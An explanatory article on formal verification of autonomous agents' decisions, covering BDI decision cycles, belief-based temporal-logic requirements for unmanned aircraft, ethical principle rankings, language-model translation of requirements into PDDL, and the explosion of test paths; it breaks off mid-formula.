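# Verifying the Decisions of Autonomous Agents That Act on Their Own Goals and Beliefs

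## What these agents are and what verifying their decisions means

An autonomous agent is software that chooses its own actions from its goals and its beliefs about the current situation, without a human directing it at the time. A belief is a statement that the program treats as true, though it may be false or incomplete. *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, by Dennis and Fisher, gives the usual reasons for building such software. Planetary rovers and deep-sea vehicles are hard to steer from a distance, stock markets move faster than any person can react, one operator cannot manage two hundred unmanned aircraft, and an agent is sometimes cheaper than a trained pilot.

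Anyone who releases such an agent must first establish that it will make acceptable decisions without supervision. Whether a decision is acceptable depends partly on what the agent believed at the time. Methods for checking decisions are most mature for agents whose goals a programmer has written down. They are much less mature for agents built on large language models (neural networks trained on large amounts of text), whose goals are not written in their code.

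### Automatic, adaptive and autonomous systems

Michael Fisher, a computer scientist at the University of Manchester, sorts systems by where their decisions come from, a distinction set out in Fisher and Dennis's *Verifiable Autonomy*. An automatic system carries out fixed activities. A washing machine fills, washes, rinses and spins; the owner may pick a temperature, but the designer set every option in advance. An adaptive system adjusts its activity to feedback from its surroundings, usually through a tight control loop. Cruise control, for example, opens the throttle uphill and eases it downhill. An autonomous system decides from its own motivations and its beliefs at the moment of decision. A driverless car is autonomous in this sense if it has the goal of reaching another city, believes that its battery will not last, and chooses to leave the motorway to find a charger.

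Dennis and Fisher illustrate the border between adaptive and autonomous systems with a legged robot that walks in a straight line over tarmac, ice and sand, shortening its steps on the ice and lifting its feet higher on the sand. This behaviour is flexible, but they would not call it decision-making unless the robot could also leave its path to examine something of interest. They concede that the border is often hard to draw, particularly for anyone who wants a definition that does not depend on how the system works inside. For example, one could credit a thermostat with the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees, but Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) remark in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* that its behaviour is so simple that talk of goals and beliefs adds nothing.

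Autonomy also comes in degrees. PACT, a scale common in aerospace, runs from level 0, where a person does everything except the actual operation, to level 5, where the system acts and at most informs someone afterwards. At one level in between, the system acts unless a human objects. Verifying decisions in advance matters more at higher levels, because fewer people can stop a bad one.

An autonomous decision is not necessarily better than an automatic one. *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes an agent with a permanently broken sensor that flips colours. The agent trusts the sensor, reasons rationally from its readings, and so makes the worst possible choice, while an automatic system that follows a fixed rule does better. Autonomy is attractive because it might allow a system to cope with situations that no designer foresaw.

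### How a BDI agent decides

The best-studied way to program such an agent is to give it explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, which makes it a BDI agent. The idea goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who described people as planning agents. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff gave it a formal logic in the 1990s, and many programming languages have followed. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) traces this history. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) defines beliefs as the agent's information about itself, other agents and its environment; desires as its long-term goals; and intentions as the goals it is now pursuing. The agent receives new information as percepts, which are pieces of data from its sensors or from other software.

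The programmer also supplies a library of plans. *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) divides a plan into three parts: the event that triggers it, a context condition that must be true before the agent may use it, and a body of steps. The paper's example is an agent with the goal of going home and three plans for getting there.

| Plan | Context condition | Steps |
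|---|---|---|
| Train | A train is imminent | Walk to the station; check that the train is on time; catch it; walk home |
| Bicycle | It is not raining and the agent has a bicycle | Cycle home |
| Bus | None; the plan is always usable | Walk to the bus stop; check that buses are running; catch one; walk home |

Take a wet afternoon on which the agent believes that a train is imminent. Its decision cycle runs as follows.

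1. An event occurs, either outside the agent or inside a plan already under way. Here it is the arrival of the goal "go home".
2. The agent collects the relevant plans, meaning those whose trigger matches the event. All three match.
3. It tests the context conditions of those plans against its beliefs, which leaves the applicable plans. The train and the bus pass. The bicycle does not, because of the rain.
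4. It selects one applicable plan. Platforms differ in how they do this, and Winikoff and Cranefield make no assumption about it. Suppose the agent picks the train.
5. It executes the steps in order. A step may be an action, or it may be a new event that sends the agent through the same cycle one level down. The agent walks to the station and checks the train.
6. If a step fails, the plan fails, and the agent looks again for an applicable plan, leaving out any it has already tried. The trains are delayed and it is still raining, so the agent turns to the bus.

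Now suppose the bus drivers are on strike. The bus plan fails as well, but if the rain has since stopped, the bicycle plan has become applicable. When no applicable plan remains, the event itself fails, and so does any larger plan that depended on it. Some platforms handle failure differently. Jason, a widely used BDI language, posts a failure event and leaves the response to a plan the programmer writes, while 2APL allows rules that rewrite the failed plan.

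Retrying makes these agents robust but also hard to check, because each failure can lead to a new attempt and the number of possible runs grows steeply. A planning program can drop an idea that reaches a dead end without consequence, because it has only been reasoning, but a BDI agent acts as it goes. An agent that gives up on taking the train home, for example, is already at the station. If "has a bicycle" means only that the agent owns one, it may then adopt a plan to ride home on a bicycle that it left at the office. The mistake comes from the order of events rather than from any single plan, so someone who reads the plans one at a time will probably miss it.

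### The decision-maker and the machinery beneath it

A real vehicle needs a lot of software besides plans and beliefs. An aircraft, for example, has to make constant small corrections to hold its heading in a crosswind. Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe a layered design that separates this work from the large choices. Hardware (sensors, motors, propulsion) is at the bottom, continuous control such as an autopilot is in the middle, and an agent at the top decides where to go and what to do in an emergency. The autopilot can fly to a destination without help, so the agent is needed only when the destination changes or something unexpected happens. According to Fisher and Dennis, the agent takes over the decisions that the human pilot used to make.

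This split helps verification mainly by limiting the number of situations the agent has to consider. The agent usually works with alerts from the control layer rather than exact sensor values. Each alert is either on or off, such as one that signals when fuel falls below a threshold. A computer can list every combination of these alerts, but it cannot list every possible movement of an aircraft, because those movements form a continuum. The second half of Fisher and Dennis's *Verifiable Autonomy* describes the agent as typically finite, though its choices may vary, and the control part as typically predictable, though it faces potentially infinite circumstances. Formal proof therefore suits the agent, mathematical analysis and simulation suit the control systems, and the hardware needs trials in real surroundings.

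Even so, the aim is to keep the agent as small as possible and leave the complexity to the layers below. In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems* (2014), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research organisation, Fisher said that an agent's high-level rules remain fairly transparent as they multiply, but that the methods of proof do not scale so well.

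Fisher and colleagues later split the upper part of the design into two layers. A rules layer handles ordinary situations, and a principles layer takes over when the rules give no answer or when breaking one may be justified, as when a car crosses to the wrong side of a clear road to pass an obstacle. They compare the full design, from the lowest layer up, to the autopilot, the rules of the air and airmanship in aviation.

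In the layered design, all of the agent's beliefs about the world come from the layers below, and any of them may be wrong. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, a 2013 paper from the same line of work, therefore limits its guarantees to the system's decisions and does not cover their external effects. It argues that the most crucial thing to establish is that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe.

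That formulation puts the agent's reasons at the centre, and Fisher, Dennis and Webster defend the emphasis. With ordinary software, they observe, engineers care about what the program does and when it does it. With autonomous software they often need to know why as well. Fisher and colleagues give the example of two cars that break the speed limit. One has a false belief about what the limit is. The other believes that going faster for a moment is the best or only way to avoid an accident. A log of speeds and times would look the same for both, yet the remedies have nothing in common. The first car needs a better map or camera, and the second needs somebody to decide whether its priorities are right. (They may not be lawful, at any rate: in Germany, according to Fisher and colleagues, the courts did not accept even a threat to life as grounds for speeding.)

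Fisher, Dennis and Webster also want to distinguish an agent that knowingly takes a dangerous option from one that does so unknowingly because its information about the world was too poor. They compare this with how we judge people, whom we regard as acting safely if they weighed the information they had and competently chose the safest course. We can only ask people for their reasons, but we can find a BDI agent's reasons by inspecting its program. They therefore prefer what they call rational agents, which have explicit reasons for their choices and should be able to explain them. A neural network can also act autonomously, but its reasons are often opaque.

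The comparison with people is imperfect because we also blame people who ought to have known better. An agent that never questions a doubtful sensor could meet this standard and still cause repeated accidents. So besides a proof about the agent's reasons, we also need separate evidence about its sensors.

### What it means to verify a decision

Dennis and Fisher use "verification" to mean any process of checking that a system matches its specification. Validation checks whether the system meets the real need, which the specification may describe poorly. For example, if the specification for the go-home agent requires only that it get home each day, an agent that always waits for the last bus and arrives at midnight passes verification but fails validation.

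One way to verify a system is to test it by running it and comparing its behaviour with the specification. Winikoff and Cranefield warn against confusing a correct run with one that achieves its goal. A traffic-control agent might achieve its goal by turning every light at a junction green, but this behaviour is incorrect. Conversely, if an accident has blocked the only useful bridge, an agent that fails to route cars across it has behaved correctly.

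Testing covers only the runs that someone has tried. Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a system, or a model of it, has a stated property. Fisher and colleagues describe certification as a legal rather than scientific assessment, in which an independent body determines that a system complies with the regulations. Proofs and test results can support a certificate, but the certifying body decides whether to grant it.

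A proof needs an exactly worded property, and temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, supplies the wording. Its two basic operators are "always", written □, and "eventually", written ◇. At a crossroads, a sensible requirement is that it is always the case that the two roads do not both have a green light:

□ ¬(north–south green ∧ east–west green)

where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". For a car waiting at a red light, one would also require ◇(green): eventually its light turns green. The first requirement is a safety property and the second a liveness property. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, gloss these as "something bad never happens" and "something good will eventually happen". A specification usually needs both, since a junction with every light stuck on red is perfectly safe in this sense. Nor does "eventually"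 set a deadline. A green light next year would satisfy it, and a requirement with a time limit needs a richer logic.

Model checking is a form of formal verification that explores every reachable state of a system. Fisher and Dennis explain it with a small program that sets a number x at random to 1, 2, 3 or 4. Until x is 2, the program repeatedly adds 1 if x is less than 2 and subtracts 1 if x is greater. The property to prove is ◇(x = 2), which means that x eventually equals 2. The property holds because x reaches 2 in all four possible runs: it starts at 2, goes from 1 to 2, goes from 3 to 2, or goes from 4 through 3 to 2.

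A model checker reaches the same result by a detour. It takes the negation of the property, in this case □(x ≠ 2), "x is always different from 2", and searches for a run of the program that satisfies it. In terms of sets, the property holds exactly when

(runs of the program) ∩ (runs that violate the property) = ∅

that is, when the two sets have no member in common. If the search turns up a common member, that run is a counterexample, a step-by-step record of how the system goes wrong, and engineers prize it for debugging. The checker may work on a model that engineers have built of the system or, in program model checking, on the running program itself. In both cases the answer is only as good as the property and the description of the surroundings that people have fed in.

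For agents, the logic adds operators for beliefs, goals and intentions. These can express the requirement that the go-home agent never intends to cycle while it believes that it is raining. The context condition of the bicycle plan does not guarantee this, because the agent may set off in the dry and receive a percept of rain halfway home, and nothing in the cycle described above makes it check the condition again once a plan is under way. An exhaustive search would find that run. The agent does satisfy the weaker property that it never selects the bicycle plan while it believes that it is raining. Whether this is good enough is a question for validation. Both properties concern the agent's beliefs rather than the actual weather, so an agent with a faulty rain sensor can satisfy the weaker one and still cycle home in the rain.

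### Goals in code and goals in learned parameters

This works because the go-home agent's goals, plans and context conditions are lines of code that an engineer can read and a model checker can analyse. Other agents acquire their goals from data. Training adjusts the numerical parameters of a neural network until its outputs score well, but none of those parameters is labelled with what the network now tends to pursue.

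Designers apply BDI terms more loosely to language-model agents. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) maps beliefs onto the agent's memory and its record of the state of the world, desires onto goals and constraints from users or policies, and intentions onto active plans and tool calls (the model's requests for other software to act). In this scheme the language model may draft a plan, but the surrounding program adopts, monitors and revises it under explicit rules, so verifiers can apply the methods above to those rules, at least. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) also treats BDI as a useful structure for such agents, but denies that language models have beliefs or desires in the human sense. A verifier who reads an instruction such as "get the user home safely" still does not know what goal the agent will act on, because what the model does with the instruction depends on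 its learned parameters.

Farrell and colleagues see a trade-off between symbolic agents, which are often easier to understand and verify, and learned ones, which typically scale better. They add that learned components lack an explicit meaning that a person could interpret and are highly sensitive to the data they encounter, and that turning results about a single network into guarantees about a whole system remains an open problem. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) also lists verifying the decisions of opaque AI components as an unsolved problem. If an agent's goals are written in code, a verifier can expect to determine from that code whether any run of the program violates the property, at least for a small agent. If the goals are learned, there is no such code to search, so the verifier has to rely on the agent's behaviour, the limits that other software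 places on it, or attempts to interpret its parameters.

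## Stating which decisions are acceptable

Before anyone can check an agent's decisions, someone has to write down which decisions are acceptable. For ordinary software, a safety requirement usually concerns what happens in the world, as in □¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens". *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* replaces this with a requirement on the agent's beliefs:

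□ B ¬bad

Here B means "the agent believes that". Liveness requirements change in the same way, from ◊good to ◊B good, so the agent must eventually believe that the good thing has happened.

The paper describes the new safety formula, □B ¬bad, as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". Strictly, those words describe a weaker formula, □¬B bad. Suppose an aircraft's agent has no information about whether the runway is blocked. It satisfies □¬B blocked, because it does not believe that the runway is blocked, but it violates □B ¬blocked, because it does not believe that the runway is clear either. The weaker formula therefore allows the agent to land without knowing whether the runway is clear. The stronger one requires the agent to believe that the runway is clear throughout the flight, even hours before landing. It would be more useful to require this belief only whenever the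 agent lands, which can be written as □(A land ⇒ B ¬blocked).

### Beliefs, goals, intentions and actions

Fisher, Dennis and Webster write their requirements in the property language of AJPF, a model checker for agent programs. The language adds four operators to temporal logic, and each refers to something the checker can look up inside the agent.

| Operator | Reading | When it is true |
|---|---|---|
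| B φ | The agent believes φ | φ is in its store of beliefs |
| G φ | The agent has the goal φ | φ is in its set of goals |
| I φ | The agent intends φ | φ is a goal for which it has already lined up steps |
| A φ | The agent does φ | It executes the external action φ |

With these operators they can state a general rule about choice:

B(φ ⇒ ◊bad) ⇒ ¬I φ

If the agent believes that achieving φ eventually leads to something bad, it does not intend φ. This rule is best read as a pattern, because beliefs in Gwendolen, the BDI language that Fisher, Dennis and Webster use, are plain facts, which cannot contain "eventually". For the go-home agent, an engineer would fill in the pattern with something like □(B icy_road ⇒ ¬I cycle_home).

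This way of writing requirements also changes what one can reasonably demand. Nobody can guarantee that a satellite stays on its path, because a broken fuel line may knock it off. *Verifying autonomous systems* therefore asks for an attempt to return:

□(B ¬on_path ⇒ ◊I on_path)

Whenever the satellite's agent believes that it is off the path, it must eventually form the intention to go back. A failed attempt does not violate this requirement.

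The rule about bad outcomes has two gaps. It treats the belief that something leads to harm as all or nothing, but most real choices involve likelihoods. Fisher, Dennis and Webster leave this to future work, in which they would like to verify that an agent never picks a course it believes is more likely to end badly than its other options. The rule also gives no guidance when every course leads to something bad. An agent that followed it strictly would then intend nothing, even if it were flying an aircraft that was running out of fuel.

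### Two reasons for the change, and an objection

The first reason to place requirements on an agent's beliefs rather than on outcomes is practical. Fisher, Dennis and Webster point out that no model of the real world is exact, so nobody can be certain what an action will do. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* adds that a proof about outcomes depends on assumptions in the simulated world that users, and sometimes the modellers, may not notice. A requirement on beliefs avoids much of this problem, because a verifier can supply every combination of percepts and check how the agent responds.

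The second reason is the difference between deliberate and accidental danger. Fisher, Dennis and Webster suggest that the public especially will care whether a robot caused danger knowingly, and that few safeguards would protect anyone from a "vindictive" robot. They call an agent "innocent" if it caused danger because its beliefs were not accurate enough. They compare this with aircraft certification, where the safety argument usually assumes that a pilot with the right information will try to keep the aircraft safe, and rarely examines that assumption. A verifier can examine how a BDI agent makes such choices.

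The obvious objection is that an agent with false beliefs can pass the check and still do harm. The go-home agent's faulty rain sensor was a mild case, and one of their own examples is more serious. A robot searches a collapsed building for survivors, and the requirement is

□(B can_leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area_empty))

so that the robot believes it can leave only if it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. Suppose that a survivor lies under rubble where the sensors cannot detect her. The robot concludes that the area is empty, leaves, and satisfies the requirement. Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept this result and maintain that the system is not incorrect.

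The objection shows that such a proof, on its own, is not evidence that the robot is safe to release. But the proof can rule out a fault that sensor tests cannot, namely that the robot would abandon a survivor it *had* detected. Better sensors would not correct that fault. Fisher, Dennis and Webster divide the old question of whether a system is correct into two: whether it chooses correctly given its beliefs, and how accurate those beliefs are.

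Requirements on beliefs can favour ignorant agents, because an agent that recognises fewer dangers can make fewer choices that it believes to be dangerous. A programmer could make a failing agent pass by deleting the code that recognises the danger, and checking the formula would not reveal the deletion.

### Three Rules of the Air

Regulators expect an unmanned aircraft to behave at least as well as one with a pilot. "Human equivalent" is hard to define, so Fisher, Dennis and Webster started from a very small subset of the Rules of the Air, which human pilots in the UK must follow. They wrote an agent to control an unmanned aircraft, along with a simulated sensor unit, navigation manager and air traffic controller. They then turned three rules into formulas and verified them with AJPF.

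| Rule, in brief | Formula |
|---|---|
| If two aircraft approach head-on and may collide, each turns right | □(B objectIsApproaching ⇒ B direction(right)) |
| Near an aerodrome, make all turns to the left unless told otherwise | □((B changeHeading ∧ B nearAerodrome ∧ ¬B toldOtherwise) ⇒ ¬B direction(right)) |
| Do not taxi at an aerodrome without permission | □(B taxiing ⇒ B taxiClearanceGiven) |

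The head-on formula checks the direction in which the agent believes it is flying. If the rudder has jammed and the agent has not noticed, the aircraft may fly straight on while the formula holds. The formula is also stricter than the rule in one respect, because it omits the condition that there must be a danger of collision. An agent that sensibly ignored a distant aircraft would therefore fail the check. Read literally, the formula also leaves no time to react, since the agent must believe that it is heading right at the same moment as it believes that something is approaching. Writing ◊B direction(right) instead would allow a delay of any length, even one that lasts until after a collision. The formula also covers only one aircraft, although the rule applies to both.

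The aerodrome formula requires that the agent not believe it is turning right. This is weaker than requiring it to believe it is turning left, so an agent with no belief about its direction satisfies the formula whichever way it turns. The exception for instructions is looser still, because the formula requires nothing once the agent believes that the controller has told it otherwise. An agent that hears an instruction to turn right but turns left anyway therefore satisfies the formula. So does an agent that keeps turning left, in breach of the instruction, because the radio message never arrived.

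The taxi formula misses an aircraft that starts to roll because its brakes have slipped, if the agent still believes the aircraft is parked. It also accepts any belief that permission exists, even one based on a clearance meant for another aircraft.

Adding conditions could repair most of these gaps, but the gap between believed and actual direction follows from the decision to write requirements about beliefs.

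The first two formulas can also contradict each other. Suppose that an aircraft is in the middle of a left turn near an aerodrome, has received no special instructions, and detects another aircraft coming straight at it. The first formula requires the agent to believe that its direction is right, and the second requires it not to, so no agent can satisfy both. The conflict may be avoidable, because Fisher, Dennis and Webster explain changeHeading as turning for the purpose of navigation. If the agent stops believing changeHeading as soon as it starts an avoidance turn, the second formula no longer applies. A more explicit solution is to add ¬B objectIsApproaching to the conditions of the second formula, which gives collision avoidance priority. Either way, an engineer has to decide which rule takes priority, because the rules as quoted do not specify it. Fisher, Dennis and Webster count finding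 inconsistencies within the rules themselves among the benefits of verification.

### Requirements that hold for the wrong reason

All three formulas have the form P ⇒ Q, which is true whenever P is false. An agent that never believes an object is approaching therefore satisfies the head-on rule in every state of every run, and an agent that never leaves the hangar satisfies all three rules. This is vacuous success, where a requirement holds only because the situation it describes never arises.

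The cause may be as trivial as a mismatched name. For example, the sensor unit might send an alert named "objectApproaching" while the agent's plans respond only to "objectIsApproaching". The agent then ignores every alert, and the model checker reports success, just as it would for an agent that always turns right.

A verifier can catch this by trying to prove that the situation never occurs:

□ ¬B objectIsApproaching

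For a working agent, an attempt to prove that it never believes something is approaching should fail, and the counterexample will be a run in which the agent forms this belief. If the attempt succeeds, the earlier proof of the head-on rule is worthless, because the rule never applies. The simulated sensor unit in the study by Fisher, Dennis and Webster generates alerts about intruding aircraft, so the belief can presumably arise there, but the formula alone does not establish this.

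One such run is still weak evidence, since an agent might respond to alerts while cruising but miss them while landing. A second requirement, □(alert ⇒ ◊B objectIsApproaching), is a stronger safeguard, where "alert" means that the sensor unit has reported an object ahead. An agent would also fail this requirement if a programmer had deleted the code that recognises danger. The requirement does not cover aircraft that the sensor unit fails to report.

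### Ranking ethical principles

Rules such as these assume that the agent has an acceptable option. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) summarises 2016 work by Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster on cases where it may have none. Their system, Ethan, uses ethical reasoning only in exceptional circumstances. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the designers assumed that testing or verification had already made its normal behaviour ethical. In an emergency, a planning program proposes plans and labels each with the ethical principles it affects, and the agent chooses among them.

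The basic unit is an ethical principle, written Eφ, which means that the agent considers it unethical to cause or allow φ to be false. An ethical policy is a pair

Pol = ⟨𝔼, ≥⟩

where 𝔼 is a finite set of principles and ≥ puts them in order. The order must be total, so that any two principles are comparable, though ties are possible. The symbol points in an unexpected direction: Eφ₁ ≥ Eφ₂ means that violating φ₁ is *no more* unethical than violating φ₂. The gravest principles therefore come last. Every policy also contains a dummy principle that sits above all the others, so that violating nothing always counts as better than violating something.

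The test case is an unmanned aircraft that has to make an emergency landing under four principles: do not harm people (f₁), do not harm animals (f₂), do not damage yourself (f₃) and do not damage property (f₄). The policy is

f₄ > f₃ > f₂ > f₁

so damage to property is the least serious violation and harm to people the most serious. The aircraft may have up to four places to land. An empty field violates nothing. An empty public road and a field with overhead power lines both violate f₄, because the landing could damage infrastructure. A field with people in it violates f₁. The agent prefers plans that violate fewer principles and less serious ones.

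The researchers then model-checked every combination of available plans and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available. The general property is that the agent selects a plan that violates a principle only because all the other available options are worse. This policy ranks the road and the power-line field equally.

This proof assumes that the plans are labelled correctly. If the planner fails to detect people in a field and labels it empty, the agent will land there and still satisfy the property. Each principle is also either violated or not, so a plan that harms one person and a plan that harms five both violate f₁ once. In the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one, this policy could not distinguish between the two options. Someone would have to add finer principles, and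 people disagree about what those should be.

Dennis and Fisher describe a similar check on a robot that can step in when a person walks towards danger. The researchers used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as a test code of ethics. These laws put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival third. The researchers gave the agent two or three possible tasks, with every combination of preferences between them under the laws. They proved, for instance, that if the robot chose a task that broke the third law, every alternative broke the first or the second. Dennis and Fisher note that this shows the program follows the ranking, but not that the people affected would agree with it.

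#### Who decides the ranking

These agents cannot choose their own moral standards, so Dennis and Fisher hold whoever develops or deploys the agents responsible for those standards. A common proposal is to ask the people affected about their values, write the answers down as an explicit ranking, and have them approve it. Dennis and Fisher argue, citing a mistake of their own, that a system built this way still needs further verification, although supporters of the proposal consider it correct by construction.

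They had programmed a smart home to apply the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. Among other conditions, the total balance must be positive and no bad consequence may be the means to a good one. In their model, people being safe was worth +10. The lights being on was worth −1, because they use electricity. The researchers wanted the house to turn on the lights and evacuate everyone if a fire broke out at night. The balance was clearly positive, at 10 − 1 = 9. But people could see only because the lights were on, and could leave only because they could see. A consequence with a negative value had become the means to their safety, so the principle ruled out the evacuation. (The simplified model breaks a second condition as well, since it lists the lights being on as an intended consequence, and intended consequences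 may not have negative value.)

Every line of the model looks sensible, and Dennis and Fisher argue that many people would have approved it. The researchers at first disagreed about how to fix it. They now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further effect of the lights being on, which removes it from the chain that leads to safety.

Checking that the agent follows its ethical theory would not have exposed this fault, because the house did exactly what the theory required. Checking a requirement drawn from a specific scenario does expose it. Here, the requirement is that the house always evacuates when there is a fire, day or night. Dennis and Fisher recommend both kinds of check. The second kind requires scenarios with a correct answer that people agree on, so it works better for fires than for trolley problems.

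A total order settles every conflict between principles in advance, apart from ties. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes a priority order that users can configure and an explanation of how the system resolved each conflict. The explanations could make a bad ranking easier to notice, but someone still has to choose the ranking.

### Translating requirements from ordinary language

Rules of the air, company policies and people's values start out in ordinary language, and few people can write temporal logic. An established tool, FRET (the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool), can help. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) explains that engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English, which FRET can translate automatically into temporal logic. Language models might let anyone state requirements in ordinary language, provided that the models translate them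 correctly.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls specification the bottleneck in verifying language-model agents. It reports that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language described the intended task. A model checker that works from a wrong formula can report no violation for an unsafe plan.

Both ends of the range come from a single study, *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). The lower figure is for GPT-4o given no examples, and the upper is for Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, after extra training. Both models wrote problem files in PDDL, the standard language for automated planning. A problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. The tasks came from three simple domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms, and painting floor tiles.

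Many different PDDL files can describe the same task, so Zuo and colleagues compared the files' structure rather than their text. Their program turns each file into a graph of objects and facts, adds everything that the goal implies, and looks for a one-to-one match between the objects that makes the two graphs identical. A parser could read 96.1% of GPT-4o's files and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right problem. A planner would therefore usually have produced a valid plan for the wrong task.

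Some of these errors were less serious than the total suggests. Zuo and colleagues found that many occurred because models added object types that the given domains did not use. When the researchers ignored this mistake, accuracy rose sharply. The models are also old now, and the benchmark tests descriptions of tasks, whereas safety requirements are usually prohibitions.

Newer results vary widely. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on a sample of Planetarium tasks and let it revise its answers up to twice after automatic feedback. The model scored 26.7% without a worked example in the prompt and 41.7% with one. On a second benchmark, AutoPlanBench, it scored 84.2% without an example and 71.4% with one. AutoPlanBench's descriptions come from templates that put the formal problem into words, which may make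 them easier to translate back.

Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood reached a much more favourable result in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026). Six models from 2025 answered between 92% and 96% of 90 cases correctly. Employees of the authors' own company, which works on planning software, wrote the goals informally, and more than half of the goals came from people with no PDDL experience. The models were given the domain and the list of objects and had to translate only the goal, which made the task easier. But half of the goals could not be expressed in the given domain, and the models had to recognise this and refuse, which made it harder. Each model produced a formal goal for two to four of those 45 cases. These are the worst errors for verification, because the user receives a well-formed statement with no warning that it differs from what they meant.

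The gap between 25% and 96% therefore reflects different tasks, prompts and scoring methods as well as better models, and none of these figures carries over directly to safety requirements for agents. Temporal logic has its own difficulties. *LTLGuard* (2026) lists ambiguous requirements for which the generated formula differed from the expected one, but the expected formula may be only one of several fair readings. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), which covers requirements about what groups of agents can bring about, relies partly on another language model to judge whether two formulas have the same meaning. The names in its formulas come from the wording of each request, so there is no shared model of a system on which to compare the formulas.

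A language model is an unreliable judge, at least in the PDDL setting. Rosa and colleagues used one to check whether each translation was faithful to the description. When they inspected 24 of its verdicts by hand, they agreed with 13. The model had accepted three unfaithful translations and rejected eight faithful ones. They also ran newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and again found that the translations often passed the automatic checks but matched the reference problem much less consistently.

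Planning goals and ordinary temporal formulas also lack operators for belief and intention, so we learn little from these tests about requirements like those for the unmanned aircraft. For example, a translator could turn the head-on rule into □(objectIsApproaching ⇒ direction(right)). This formula is readable, but without the two belief operators (B) it is a requirement on the world, which the agent's program alone cannot guarantee.

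Trying a formula by hand on a few short runs is worthwhile before relying on it, whether a person or a language model wrote it. For the head-on rule, a run in which the agent sees the other aircraft and turns left should violate the formula, and it does. But a run in which the agent never notices the other aircraft and flies into it satisfies the formula. If the engineer expected a violation there, the requirement still lacks a condition on what the agent must notice.

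## How far testing can go

Testing is the simplest way to check an agent against a requirement, but it is hard to know when to stop. A test adequacy criterion defines what a set of tests must cover to be enough.

The "all paths" criterion requires at least one test for every path through the program from start to finish. The "all edges" criterion, also called branch coverage, requires only that every option at every choice point occurs in some test. A program that makes ten yes-or-no choices in a row has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths, but two tests, one in which every answer is yes and one in which every answer is no, cover all its edges.

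Testers usually regard "all paths" as impractical, because a program with a loop can have infinitely many paths. Winikoff and Cranefield nevertheless chose it for BDI agents. Their main model has no loops, since an agent tries each plan for a goal at most once. They also argue that the criterion suits agents, whose behaviour can depend on which plans have failed. Even "all paths" is not a complete check, because it ignores the values of variables. For example, a program that only squares a number has the same single path for every number.

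### Counting the go-home agent's runs

The go-home agent has few enough possible runs to count by hand. Its train plan has four steps, its bicycle plan one and its bus plan four. Suppose all three plans are applicable and the agent may try them in any order. If nothing can fail, there are three runs, one for each plan.

Now suppose that any step can fail. A plan stops at the first failure, so a four-step plan can succeed in one way and fail in four. The bicycle plan, which has one step, can succeed in one way and fail in one.

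| What happens | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| The first plan succeeds | 1 + 1 + 1 | 3 |
| One plan fails and the next succeeds | 2 × (4 + 1 + 4) | 18 |
| Two plans fail and the last succeeds | 2 × (4×1 + 4×4 + 1×4) | 48 |
| All three plans fail | 6 × (4 × 1 × 4) | 96 |

The 2 in the second row is the number of plans left to choose from after a failure. The 2 in the third row is the number of orders in which two given plans can fail, and the 6 in the last row is the number of orders in which three can fail. The agent gets home in 3 + 18 + 48 = 69 runs and fails in 96, for a total of 165.

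Next, replace every step with a goal of the same shape, so that "walk to the station", for example, has three plans of its own with four, one and four steps. Each step of the original plans can now succeed in 69 ways and fail in 96. A plan with four such steps succeeds in

69⁴ = 22,667,121 ways.

It can fail at its first step in 96 ways, at its second in 69 × 96 ways, and so on:

96 × (1 + 69 + 69² + 69³) = 32,000,640 ways.

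The bicycle plan has only one step, so it succeeds in 69 ways and fails in 96. The same four cases now give:

- the first plan succeeds: 2 × 22,667,121 + 69 ≈ 4.5 × 10⁷ runs
- one plan fails and the next succeeds: about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ runs
- two plans fail and the last succeeds: about 4.2 × 10¹⁷ runs
- all three plans fail: 6 × 32,000,640 × 96 × 32,000,640 ≈ 5.9 × 10¹⁷ runs

The total is about 10¹⁸ runs. The agent has only 10 goals and 30 plans, but a computer running a million tests a second would need roughly 32,000 years to try every run. If nothing could fail, this larger agent would have 3⁴ + 3 + 3⁴ = 165 runs (by coincidence, the same number as before).

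### Larger agents

Winikoff and Cranefield derived formulas for agents with a regular structure. Every goal has j applicable plans. Every plan above the lowest level has k sub-goals, with ℓ actions before, between and after them, and there are d levels of goals. Write S for the number of successful runs and F for the number of failing ones. A goal g whose plans are all of type p then has

S(g) = Σ (from i = 1 to j) [j! / (j − i)!] × F(p)^(i−1) × S(p)

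F(g) = j! × F(p)^j

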